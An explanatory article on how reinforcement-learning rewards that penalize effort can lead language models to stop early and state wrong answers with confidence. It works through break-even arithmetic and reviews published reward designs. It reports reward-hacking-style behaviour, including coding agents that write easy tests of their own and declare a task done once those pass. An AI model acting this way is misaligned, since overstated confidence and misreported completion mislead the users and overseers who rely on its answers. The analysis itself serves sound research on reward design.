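# Early stopping with confident wrong answers when a reward mixes correctness and cost

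## What the failure is

Metric-boundary abuse is a descriptive label for a failure that can appear when developers train an AI system by reinforcement learning, using a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes effort. In reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the penalty for effort is too large, the system scores best by stopping early, even when its answer is probably wrong. The failure is complete when the system also presents that answer as certain.

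Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. An immediate guess has no penalty and is right one time in five, so it earns 0.20 on average. Working the problem through raises the chance of a right answer to 60%, but the developers subtract 0.44 points for the work, so it earns 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16 on average. Guessing therefore earns 0.04 more, even though it is wrong four times in five. Working would earn more if the penalty were below 0.40, the average gain from the extra accuracy.

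### The vocabulary

The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes a learning agent that observes the state of the world and a reward, acts, and aims for the largest total reward over time. For a language model answering a question, the state is the question plus everything the model has written or looked up so far. The policy is the trained system seen as a rule for choosing its next action. That action might be writing another token (one of the word fragments that make up its text), searching the web, or giving the final answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question.

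Stopping is an action like any other, so training can make it more or less likely. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), a run ends when the agent calls a tool named Finish or reaches a cap of 25 steps. Before the cap, the policy alone determines when the run ends.

The correctness reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward alone, a right answer earns the same whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). But long reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting (Zhu and Li's survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). So developers subtract an effort penalty, λ, from the reward for each unit of tokens, time or tool calls.

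Most published rewards of this sort fit a single form, according to *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026): an accuracy reward plus a weighted length term. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula as

R(y|x) = R_acc(y|x) − α f(|y|),

where y is the response to prompt x, |y| is its length, f rescales that length, and α sets how heavy the charge is. In the example above the whole term α f(|y|) equals 0.44 for the worked answer and zero for the guess.

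Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a system says it is "80% sure" of each of a hundred answers and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that confidence level. An answer with no hedge reads as a claim of near certainty.

### Three tests

An answer is a case of metric-boundary abuse when all of these hold:

1. More work was available, and it would have raised the chance of a right answer.
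2. Stopping raised the score: on average, answering at that point paid more than doing the work.
3. The answer carried less doubt than its chance of being right deserved.

The tests concern probabilities rather than individual outcomes. In the example, one guess in five is right, but the policy behaves no better when it guesses correctly. A single transcript therefore rarely shows whether the policy has this failure. Checking for it requires running the policy many times on the same question and comparing accuracy and reward at different lengths.

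More work might not always have helped. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) sampled responses to mathematics questions from three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, and sorted the questions by how often each model got them right. On questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time, length made little difference. On those it solved 25% of the time or less, accuracy stayed low at every length. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses and was lower for shorter and longer responses. The models were not made to write more or less, so the comparison does not establish what would happen if a model were made to continue. It does suggest that the failure occurs mostly on questions the policy can solve some of the time.

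Some short cases show where the line falls.

A model is asked "what is 7 × 8?" and immediately answers 56. Stopping there raises its score, which is what the effort penalty is for. This is not a failure, because more work would have added nothing and the model's certainty is justified.

A model searches once for an obscure date, finds nothing and answers "I don't know". More searching might have found the date, but stopping may still have been the better choice. The model claimed nothing false, so at worst it stopped too soon. Training on correctness alone tends to remove such answers. In *BAPO* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 18.75% of questions when the prompt allowed it, but only 3.65% after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward.

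Long wrong answers fail in a different way. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a response by the model QwQ-32B-Preview that found a workable approach within its first 411 tokens, used about 7,270 more on other approaches, and ended with a guess that none of the reasoning supported. A reward that penalizes effort would have given that response nearly the full penalty and no credit for correctness. The model may well have overstated its certainty, but it did not gain by stopping early.

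The model shows the full failure if it answers the problem from the opening example with "The answer is 12", gives no working, and is wrong. Working would have tripled its chance of being right, but guessing had the higher expected reward, 0.20 against 0.16. The model also stated its answer as if it were nearly certain, when it had only a one-in-five chance of being right.

### Stopping too soon and claiming too much

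If only the wording of that last reply changed, to "perhaps 12, but this is a guess and I would give it one chance in five", the stated doubt would be correct, but the policy would still have stopped too soon. The reverse also happens, when a policy does all the work, reaches its 60% chance of being right, and presents the answer as certain.

The two faults need different repairs. If the effort penalty in the example is halved, doing the work incurs a penalty of 0.22 and yields a reward of 0.38, well above the reward for guessing. The policy then does the work, but it still has no reason to hedge because its reward doesn't depend on how sure it sounds. Rewarding accurate stated confidence can teach the policy to label a guess honestly, but it leaves the effort penalty too high.

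In this literature, "confidence" can also mean how early a model settles on its answer, which is easy to confuse with the certainty it states. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut a model's written reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, demanded an immediate answer at each, and recorded how often that answer matched the model's final one. They call a high match from the very start premature confidence, because the answer was in place before the reasoning began. Such a model can write two thousand tokens after it has in effect stopped working on the problem, so a token count will overstate its work. The match does not measure how much doubt the model expresses to the user.

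Agreement between runs doesn't justify confidence in an answer, either. Mehta and Datta ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B about ten times on each of 100 questions. On 21 of the 94 questions they could analyse, at least 60% of the runs gave the same answer, but at most 20% were correct.

### What it is not

The opposite fault is overthinking. In *ThinkBrake* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Thinking often reached a right answer, kept going, and finished with a wrong one. Stopping at the best point, chosen with hindsight, would have corrected 61% of its failures on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 44% fewer tokens. No working system has that hindsight, but the result is a good reason not to treat early stopping as a fault in itself. It also explains why a penalty on effort can improve a policy as well as damage it.

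The failure also does not require tampering with a grader, as a coding agent does when it rewrites the tests it has to pass. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a few easy ones of their own, and declared the task done once those passed. They did not change any expected values or the reward function. Fu connects this habit with reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues study reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). This explanation does not require the reward to penalize effort, and Fu regards the cause as still unclear. Usage of the term "reward hacking" also varies, and *Learning When to Stop* (2025) applies it to a model that trades accuracy for shorter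 reasoning without any tampering.

Stopping early because the user chose speed is another separate case. Someone who asks for a rough figure in ten seconds, or sets a budget of 500 tokens, has decided how much work the answer deserves, and some training methods teach models to keep to such budgets. A policy that stops at that limit has not stopped too soon, because it could not do more work, but it should still be honest about any doubt in its answer.

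### Where the fault lies

A policy that guesses in the opening example is correctly maximising the reward its developers wrote. The mistake is in how that reward weighs cost against correctness, and it can be a single wrong number. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had already treated misspecified reward functions as a standard way for reinforcement learning to go wrong.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) contains a clean instance. A Llama model with one billion parameters trained on correctness minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps its average response on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. Putting those figures into the reward gives 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training and 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 after it. The model got a third worse at arithmetic and its score rose by about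 40%. (The figures cover stopping only, with no measure of how certain the answers sounded.)

A reward can also go wrong when it penalizes length only in correct answers. In *Think Twice* (2026), a correct solution earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct solution to the same question, and 0.5 if it was longer. Once at least 11 of 16 attempts at a question were correct, training made every longer correct solution less likely, however sound its reasoning.

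Short answers alone don't show that the cost penalty is badly set. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank almost to nothing under GRPO, a common training method, with a reward for the outcome and no length penalty. Attributing short answers to the penalty requires comparing the reward for stopping with the reward that continuing would have earned.

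### Names in the literature

The term "metric-boundary abuse" does not appear to come from any published work. Researchers have names for parts of this failure, but several of those names have more than one meaning.

"Reward collapse" is the most exact term. Lee and colleagues use it for a sudden, severe drop in both length and accuracy during training. Their working criterion is that average reasoning length falls below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems) while accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. Unlike "metric-boundary abuse", which describes an answer, the term describes a whole training run, and it does not cover stated certainty. "Length collapse" is looser. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) uses it both for runs whose responses shrink and for runs whose responses grow to the token limit.

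The meaning of "underthinking" has nearly reversed. Wang and colleagues introduced the term for models that drop promising lines of reasoning too early, and the wrong answers they studied used 225% more tokens on average than the right ones. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), it means abnormally short or skipped reasoning. The later sense applies when *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) warns that length penalties can move a policy from cutting redundant reasoning to underthinking.

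The term "premature commitment" poses a similar difficulty. Mehta and Datta use it only for settling early in a way that prevents useful revision. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, uses it for a provably wrong first move that the model builds on for at least three more steps, so the answer can be very long. Neither definition involves a reward, so a model can commit prematurely even if its training never penalized effort.

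## When a guess pays more than further work

The opening example compared a guess with one longer attempt, but a policy can usually stop at many different lengths. Guessing is best only if it earns more reward than stopping at any other length. That depends on how heavily the reward penalizes effort and how quickly extra work improves the answer.

### The break-even price

Let n be the length of an attempt in thousands of tokens, and let p(n) be the chance of a right answer if the policy stops there. An additive reward subtracts the cost of the work whether the answer is right or wrong. (Some rewards subtract it only from right answers, which changes the arithmetic.) If λ is the effort price per thousand tokens, the expected reward is

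p(n) − λn.

An immediate guess uses no tokens and earns p0. An attempt of length T earns pT − λT, where pT is its chance of being right. The two earn the same when

λ = (pT − p0) / T.

The right-hand side is the accuracy gained per thousand tokens, averaged over the whole attempt. Its value depends on the attempt's length. Working is worthwhile if at least one length gives a higher expected reward than guessing, so the break-even penalty per thousand tokens for a question is the largest of these values.

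In an invented example, accuracy on a question rises from 20% with no work to 70% after 8,000 tokens. The middle columns show the expected reward under four penalties for effort.

| Tokens (thousands) | Chance of being right | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.11 | Price at which it ties with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | n/a |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
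| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.0625 |

At a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the longest attempt earns the highest reward. Above 0.025, the penalty for the last four thousand tokens outweighs the ten points of accuracy they add, so the best length falls to four thousand tokens. It stays there until the penalty reaches 0.10, where a four-thousand-token attempt and an immediate guess both earn 0.20. Just above 0.10, the best length is zero, and accuracy falls from 60% to 20%.

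Developers who raise the penalty in small steps may get no warning of this change. Between 0.025 and 0.10, the best policy does the same amount of work with the same accuracy. The best available reward also barely changes at the break-even penalty, from about 0.20 just below it to exactly 0.20 above it. Developers can detect the change only by measuring accuracy or length.

Published figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen-4B scored 77.1% with an average of 8,728 tokens when its thinking mode was on, and 53.0% with 1,943 tokens when it was off. The gain of 24.1 points over 6,785 extra tokens gives a break-even penalty of about 0.036 per thousand tokens. At any higher penalty, the additive reward favours turning thinking off. Even with thinking off, the model wrote nearly 2,000 tokens on average,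 so this compares long answers with shorter ones, and some length in between might earn a higher reward than either.

Whether a token penalty is too high or too low depends on the model and the questions. The penalty per token for the Llama model described earlier was about 140 times the one for Qwen, but Llama's answers were very short. Its longer answers had gained about 0.0037 in accuracy for each extra token, less than the 0.005 penalty, so the penalty was too high there as well, though by a much smaller margin than you would expect from the raw numbers.

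### Why the best length jumps

On the invented question, the first thousand tokens add 2 points of accuracy, the second thousand add 8, and the third and fourth thousand add 15 each. A policy that stops after one or two thousand tokens has done the slow early work but misses most of the gain in accuracy.

For that reason, those two lengths are never the best choice, whatever the penalty per token. A policy that tossed a coin between guessing and doing the full four thousand tokens would use two thousand on average and be right 40% of the time, while always stopping at two thousand is right only 30% of the time. The coin toss therefore has a higher average reward, so at least one of its two options must also be better than stopping at two thousand. The same argument rules out any length whose accuracy, on a graph of accuracy against length, lies below a straight line joining two others.

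Now suppose accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly: 20%, 36%, 48%, 60% and 70% at the same five lengths. The two curves agree at zero, four and eight thousand tokens, but their best lengths change very differently as the penalty per token changes.

| λ | Slow start: best length and accuracy | Diminishing returns: best length and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 tokens, 70% | 8,000 tokens, 70% |
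| 0.05 | 4,000 tokens, 60% | 4,000 tokens, 60% |
| 0.09 | 4,000 tokens, 60% | 2,000 tokens, 48% |
| 0.11 | no work, 20% | 2,000 tokens, 48% |
| 0.14 | no work, 20% | 1,000 tokens, 36% |
| 0.17 | no work, 20% | no work, 20% |

With diminishing returns, each increase in the price removes the least productive work that remains. Developers who set the price somewhat too high lose some accuracy and can see it going. (The steps in the table come from having only five lengths to choose from. On a smooth curve the length would shrink continuously.)

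Average accuracy in real models looks more like the second curve. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced models to stop, or to keep going, at fixed token budgets. For a model labelled R1-32B, accuracy rose by 3.2 points per 500 tokens early on and fell beyond 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained a separate policy for each of many length-penalty settings. Across many of the models and benchmarks, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Past the peak, the length penalty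 and the correctness reward both favor shorter reasoning. The penalty starts to hurt accuracy only when it pushes the length well below the peak.

Average length and accuracy can fall gradually as λ, the penalty per thousand tokens, rises, even if the policy switches abruptly from full work to a guess on each question. Suppose each question needs a certain amount of work, and the chance of a right answer is 20% before that point and 70% after it. Working then raises the expected reward only if the question needs fewer than 0.5/λ thousand tokens, which is 10,000 tokens at λ = 0.05 and 5,000 at λ = 0.10. If the questions vary in difficulty, the averages fall gradually because the policy gives up on the hardest questions first. This assumes that the policy can recognize a hard question at the start, which real models can do only in part.

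Estimating p(n) from ordinary logs is also risky because hard questions tend to produce long responses. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) distinguished changes in accuracy that occur because individual attempts change their answers from those that occur because the mix of attempts still running changes. In six reasoning models, the changing mix accounted for the declining accuracy curves, while the attempts still running kept or improved their answers. Measuring p(n) therefore requires stopping the same attempts at several points and comparing their answers, since sorting finished responses by length would mix up the effects of difficulty and effort.

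### The one-step trap

With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the four-thousand-token attempt in the first table earns 0.40, twice as much as the guess. But the first thousand tokens add only 0.02 to the chance of being right, which is less than the penalty. A learner that compares stopping now with stopping one thousand tokens later would therefore stop, because continuing lowers its reward from 0.20 to 0.17. Stopping after two thousand tokens earns the same as guessing, so the learner has to compare rewards four thousand tokens ahead to find the gain.

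Work is better than guessing whenever the penalty for work is below 0.10, but the one-step comparison favours work only when the penalty is below 0.02. The comparison therefore wrongly favours guessing over most of the range in which work is worthwhile.

Optimal stopping is the theory of when to quit a process that unfolds over time. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the subject, shows that looking only one step ahead is optimal when a problem is "monotone", meaning that once the one-step rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met at every later stage. *The Monotone Case Approach* (2017) traces this class of problems to work by Chow and Robbins in 1961 and 1963. The curve with diminishing returns is monotone, but the slow-starting curve is not, because at a price of 0.05 the condition is met at zero tokens but no longer met after the first thousand.

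The same difficulty arises for methods that cut a model's reasoning short. *OS-Pruner* (2026) treats λ as the increase in confidence that justifies generating one more token. It proves that a stopping rule based only on whether the current answer is correct can lose an arbitrarily large amount of expected reward, even with exact knowledge of that correctness and the best possible threshold. Two partial attempts can be equally likely to be right if stopped now but have very different chances of being right if continued.

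Suppose that, on the invented question, half of the attempts have found a workable approach after two thousand tokens. Every attempt has a 30% chance of being right if it stops there. Another two thousand tokens would raise the promising half to 90% and leave the rest at 30%. The averages match the first table, but a policy that can tell the two groups apart continues only with the promising attempts. It reaches 60% accuracy with an average of three thousand tokens instead of four, and its break-even price rises from 0.10 to about 0.13. Judging its own progress therefore lets the policy keep working at higher prices, although above the new break-even price its accuracy still drops straight from 60% to 20%.

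In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by estimating the value of the whole remaining attempt. Their model abandons an attempt for a fixed fallback reward when the expected reward from continuing falls below that amount. They also describe an "option value of waiting", since an attempt that looks poor now may recover if the model has not already quit.

Real models can gain less from a little thinking than the model in the invented question. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared models with thinking on and off under the same token limits. On mathematics problems, a nine-billion-parameter model scored about 93% without thinking under a limit of 512 tokens. With thinking on, it scored 15.5% at that limit, 41.8% at 1,024 tokens and 66.8% at 2,048. Under limits like these, a learner that tried a little thinking would lose accuracy even if the reward did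 not penalize tokens. However, the limits cut off many attempts mid-thought, and a policy trained to be brief would probably finish sooner and lose less accuracy.

### When stopping early is the right choice

The choice between answering now and working longer for a better answer is a much older problem than language models. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how it reached the economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis during the Second World War. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and standard practice fixed the number of firings in advance. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see much earlier that one design was better. Friedman and Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

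Wald (1945) set out a general method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the tester either accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or makes another observation. Coleman writes the choice as an equation. Let b be the tester's current belief that the first of two hypotheses is true, L0 the loss from wrongly accepting the first, L1 the loss from wrongly accepting the second, and c the cost of another observation. The lowest expected loss is then

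V(b) = min{ (1 − b)L0, bL1, c + E[V(b′)] },

where b′ is the belief after the next observation and E stands for the average over what that observation might be. The first two terms are the expected losses from deciding now. The third includes the value of every later choice, so a tester who follows the equation doesn't fall into the one-step trap.

Under the equation, stopping early is often best, sometimes before collecting any evidence. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) point out that if the penalty for one observation exceeds the larger of the two possible losses, the tester should make no observations and guess from prior belief. For smaller penalties, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates at least as low. Blackwell,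 Arrow and Girshick (1949) extended the analysis in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* to choices among several actions, again with separate penalties for acting wrongly and for gathering evidence.

These results are good guidance only if the costs in the equation match the ones people face. The Navy used up real shells in each firing, and a poor choice of projectile would have done real harm. Developers often choose λ because it produces shorter answers, without asking how much waiting for a thousand tokens matters to the user. At a penalty of 0.11 per thousand tokens, four thousand tokens subtract 44% of the value of a right answer. The policy should guess if the user would give up that much to avoid the wait; otherwise, the penalty is too high.

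The penalty for a wrong answer can be set wrongly in the same way. A reward of 0 treats a wrong answer as being as harmless as no answer. If a wrong answer did as much harm as a right one did good, it would score −1 rather than 0. The gap between right and wrong would then double, and so would the break-even price in the example, to 0.20.

A standard textbook example shows how an excessive penalty affects an agent that acts over many steps. In the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig place a robot on a three-by-four grid with one blocked square and two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. Every square other than the exits carries the same small reward or penalty.

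*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows how a robot's best policy changes with the penalty for each step. At 0.04 per step, the robot takes a long, safe route to the good exit. Between 0.085 and 0.4278, it takes the shortest route to that exit and accepts some risk of slipping into the bad one. Above 1.6284, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one, worth −1.

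The break-even formula gives a rough check on that last figure. From the starting corner, the bad exit is four moves away and the good one is five. The extra move gains 2, so without slips it would be worth making at any charge below 2. Slips add to the expected cost of the longer route and bring the threshold down. (Gao's map still sends the robot towards the good exit from one square beside the bad one. Solving the equations for that square shows that it, too, switches to the bad exit once the charge passes about 1.65.)

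### Can training reach the guess?

The grid and the payoff tables describe the best policy at a given price, whereas training only moves a policy towards higher reward from wherever it starts. The argument that a high effort price produces guessing therefore has three premises:

1. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent.
2. An immediate guess has a higher expected reward than any longer attempt.
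3. Training can get from the policy's current behaviour to the guess.

The first claim describes what reinforcement learning is meant to do, and it holds on average, although some common methods rescale rewards in ways that change the effective weight on cost. The second follows by arithmetic once λ and the accuracy curve are known. The third needs more support because gradient training is local. It makes many small changes to the probabilities of the policy's actions, based on attempts the policy has made.

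Suppose first that training could only make every attempt slightly shorter or longer. On the slow-starting curve with a token penalty of 0.11, a guess earns 0.20 and a four-thousand-token attempt earns 0.16, but shortening the attempt to two thousand tokens would cut its reward to 0.08. The policy would therefore stay at four thousand tokens, even though guessing earns more, until the penalty passed 0.15. Beyond that, even on the steep part of the curve, the accuracy gained from extra tokens would be worth less than the penalty, and the policy would shorten its attempts until it was guessing. It would return to longer attempts only if the penalty fell below 0.02, because only then do small increases in length from a guess raise the reward. Between 0.02 and 0.15, the policy would keep guessing or keep making long attempts, depending on which it was already doing.

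Real policies are not confined to gradual changes in length, because their attempts at the same question vary. Suppose a policy guesses with probability q and otherwise does the full four thousand tokens of work. Its expected reward is

q × 0.20 + (1 − q)(0.60 − 4λ).

The average reward is linear in q, so it does not dip between working and guessing. If the penalty is above 0.10, every increase in the share of guesses raises the average reward, and training can increase that share without first producing attempts of medium length.

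It can do so only if the policy sometimes guesses. A batch of 16 attempts at a question will contain at least one guess about 1.6% of the time if one attempt in a thousand is a guess, and 56% of the time if one in twenty is. The third premise therefore depends on how often the starting model gives short answers. Many models can answer without visible reasoning, so they probably guess at least occasionally. The Llama run partly supports this, since its average answer shrank by more than half in 50 steps, but it does not show whether all the answers became shorter together or very short ones became more common.

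For this kind of policy too, returning to long attempts is harder than abandoning them. A guess takes a single decision to stop, while a long attempt requires the policy to continue at every point where it could stop. If a policy has a 10% chance of stopping in each hundred tokens, only about 1.5% of its attempts will reach four thousand. Davidov and colleagues note a related circularity in that the value of continuing depends on what the policy will do later. For a policy that nearly always quits within a thousand tokens, starting work on the invented question at a length penalty of 0.05 leads to a reward of about 0.17, so training discourages it from starting, even though the full attempt would earn 0.40. Lowering the penalty after a collapse, even to well below break-even, may therefore fail to restore long attempts unless the developers also return to an earlier version of the model that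 still makes them.

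## Charging wrong answers for their length

The additive reward subtracts a length penalty from every answer's score, whether the answer is right or wrong. A policy that works through a problem and fails therefore scores below zero, which is worse than the zero it would get for a wrong guess. Developers can change this by applying the length penalty only to right answers, or by adding a separate penalty for wrong ones. Either change alters how large the length penalty must be for guessing to become the better choice.

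### What a failed attempt earns

The table uses the slow-starting question again, where a guess is right 20% of the time and four thousand tokens of work raise that to 60%. The effort penalty is 0.11 per thousand tokens, just above the break-even level for the additive reward. A right guess earns 1 in every row.

| Reward | Wrong guess | Wrong after 4,000 tokens | Right after 4,000 tokens | Average for guessing | Average for working | Break-even price |
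|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | −0.44 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Correct-only cost | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.167 |
| Correctness times a discount | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.275 |
| Additive, and wrong answers lose 1 | −1 | −1.44 | 0.56 | −0.60 | −0.24 | 0.20 |

At this price guessing wins only under the plain additive reward.

The discount in the third row is e^(−λn), which reduces the value of a right answer by about 10% for each thousand tokens but never to zero. The correct-only cost instead makes a right answer worth 1 − λn, which turns negative beyond about nine thousand tokens at this λ. A right answer longer than that scores less than a wrong one.

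### Questions the policy cannot solve

Suppose the policy has no chance of solving a question at any length it tries. Under the additive reward, an attempt of n thousand tokens earns −λn. With λ = 0.11, failing after one thousand tokens scores −0.11 and failing after eight thousand scores −0.88. Only length separates the scores, so training on this question can teach the policy only that shorter attempts score higher.

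A fixed penalty for wrong answers doesn't help here because it lowers both failures' scores by the same amount, leaving the gap of 0.77 between the short one and the long one. With a correct-only cost or a discount, both failures score zero, so training on the question favors neither.

Solvable questions can look hopeless too. If a policy solves a question 5% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts has a 44% chance of containing no right answer. In those batches the additive reward favours the shortest wrong answer, even though more practice on the question might have helped. Because the same network answers every question, learning to stop early on hopeless questions could plausibly make it stop early on ones it can solve.

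### Subtracting the cost only from right answers

With a correct-only cost, an attempt of length T earns 1 − λT if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, for an average of pT(1 − λT). A free guess earns p0. The two are equal when

λ = (pT − p0) / (pT · T).

This is the additive break-even penalty per unit of length, divided by pT. On the slow-starting question it equals 0.40 / (0.60 × 4), or about 0.167 instead of 0.10, and no other length in that example gives a higher value. The break-even penalty is higher because it applies only when the policy answers correctly, so at a 60% success rate the average penalty is 60% of the full amount.

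Applying the length penalty only to correct answers matters most on hard questions. Suppose four thousand tokens of work raise the chance of a right answer from 2% to 10% on a hard question and from 50% to 90% on an easier one. Under the additive reward, the extra work is worthwhile up to a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens on the hard question and 0.10 on the easier one, so as the penalty rises, the policy abandons the hard question first. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, these limits become 0.20 and 0.11, and the order reverses. The additive limit depends on the difference between the two chances of success, while the correct-only limit depends on their ratio, which is 5 on the hard question and 1.8 on the easier one.

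Penalizing only correct answers for their length still leaves an incentive to guess when the penalty is high enough. On the slow-starting question, accuracy still falls from 60% to 20%, but just above a length penalty of 0.167 instead of 0.10. Multiple-choice questions are especially exposed because a guess has a good chance of being right. If a guess among four options is right 25% of the time and four thousand tokens raise that to 35%, the break-even penalty is only 0.07, even when wrong answers are exempt.

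Real guesses also use some tokens. If a guess has length g, the denominator becomes pT · T − p0 · g. Comparing Qwen-4B with thinking on and off gave an additive break-even penalty of 0.036 per thousand tokens. If right answers are as long as the average answer, the correct-only penalty is about 0.042, less than a fifth higher. The difference is small because the model is already right 77% of the time.

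Penalizing length only in correct answers also has a drawback, since a wrong answer can then run to any length without lowering the reward. Penalizing the length of wrong answers too would limit this waste.

### A fixed penalty for being wrong

Now let a wrong answer lose w, with the cost of the work still subtracted from every answer. A guess earns p0 − (1 − p0)w on average, and the longer attempt earns pT − (1 − pT)w − λT. Setting them equal gives

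λ = (1 + w)(pT − p0) / T.

The penalty multiplies the additive break-even price by 1 + w, which at w = 1 gives the doubling to 0.20 described earlier.

For a policy that must answer, lowering λ, the weight on effort, has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. A wrong-answer penalty of 1 with λ = 0.10 ranks all lengths in the same order as no penalty with λ = 0.05. The two designs differ only if the policy can say "I don't know", because a penalty can make declining to answer better than a poor guess. A wrong-answer penalty can also be combined with an effort term that applies only to correct answers. At w = 1, this combination raises the example's break-even λ to about 0.33.

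### The formulas of early 2025

Three papers from January and February 2025 treated wrong answers in three different ways. The first was *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on its reasoning model. The team had seen responses grow much longer during training and added a length reward to restrain them. For each question, they sampled a group of responses and computed

λᵢ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

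where λᵢ is a score for one response rather than an effort price. It runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A right answer received λᵢ, and a wrong answer received λᵢ or zero, whichever was lower. The team multiplied the result by a weight and added it to the correctness reward. A short wrong answer thus earned no bonus, but a long one still lost more than a short one.

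The protection this gives depends on the weight. Suppose a group contains only guesses and four-thousand-token attempts at the slow-starting question. With an additive cost, where every answer receives λᵢ, guessing would earn more reward on average at any weight above 0.4. Under the Kimi rule the threshold is about 0.67. With a correct-only cost, where wrong answers receive no length term, it would be 1. On a question that every attempt gets wrong, the Kimi rule still favours the shorter failures over the longest.

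The team took two other steps that are relevant to guessing. They began training without the length penalty and added it later, because it could slow early training. They also removed questions that were easy to guess, first multiple-choice and true/false questions, then any question that a model answered correctly within eight tries without reasoning. They wanted to avoid rewarding right answers that came from wrong reasoning, but the filter also lowers p0. A question with a 20% guess rate has an 83% chance of being removed. If p0 were zero, a cost charged only on correct answers would favour working over guessing as long as a right answer still earned some reward.

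Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers zero at every length and multiplied the reward for a right answer by

1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation come from the right answers to the same question. σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a setting that is at least 0 and less than 1. A right answer of any length keeps at least 1 − α of its value, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

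That ordering applies to single answers, but the choice to guess depends on average reward. Working through the question is certain to earn more on average than guessing if pT(1 − α) exceeds p0, which on the slow-starting question means an α below two thirds. Arora and Zanette also analysed a simplified setting to show how shortening can leave accuracy intact. They assumed that every question has a right response and that the policy can assign any probability to any response. Such a policy can learn to produce the shortest right response every time. These assumptions remove the uncertainty that makes guessing attractive, so the analysis doesn't rule out early stopping with confident wrong answers.

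Their results were still encouraging. After 100 training steps, a seven-billion-parameter model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy, and 30% fewer on MATH with 1% lower accuracy. On GSM8K, which has much easier problems, it used about half the tokens with similar accuracy.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, instead penalized short wrong answers more than long ones. They wanted to control length because, under a plain reward of 1 for a right answer, their models' reasoning had grown until it overran the 16,000-token window, and accuracy had fallen. Their replacement reward follows a cosine curve. In the usual setting, as length increases from zero to the limit, the reward for a right answer falls from +2 to +1, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that hits the limit receives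 −10.

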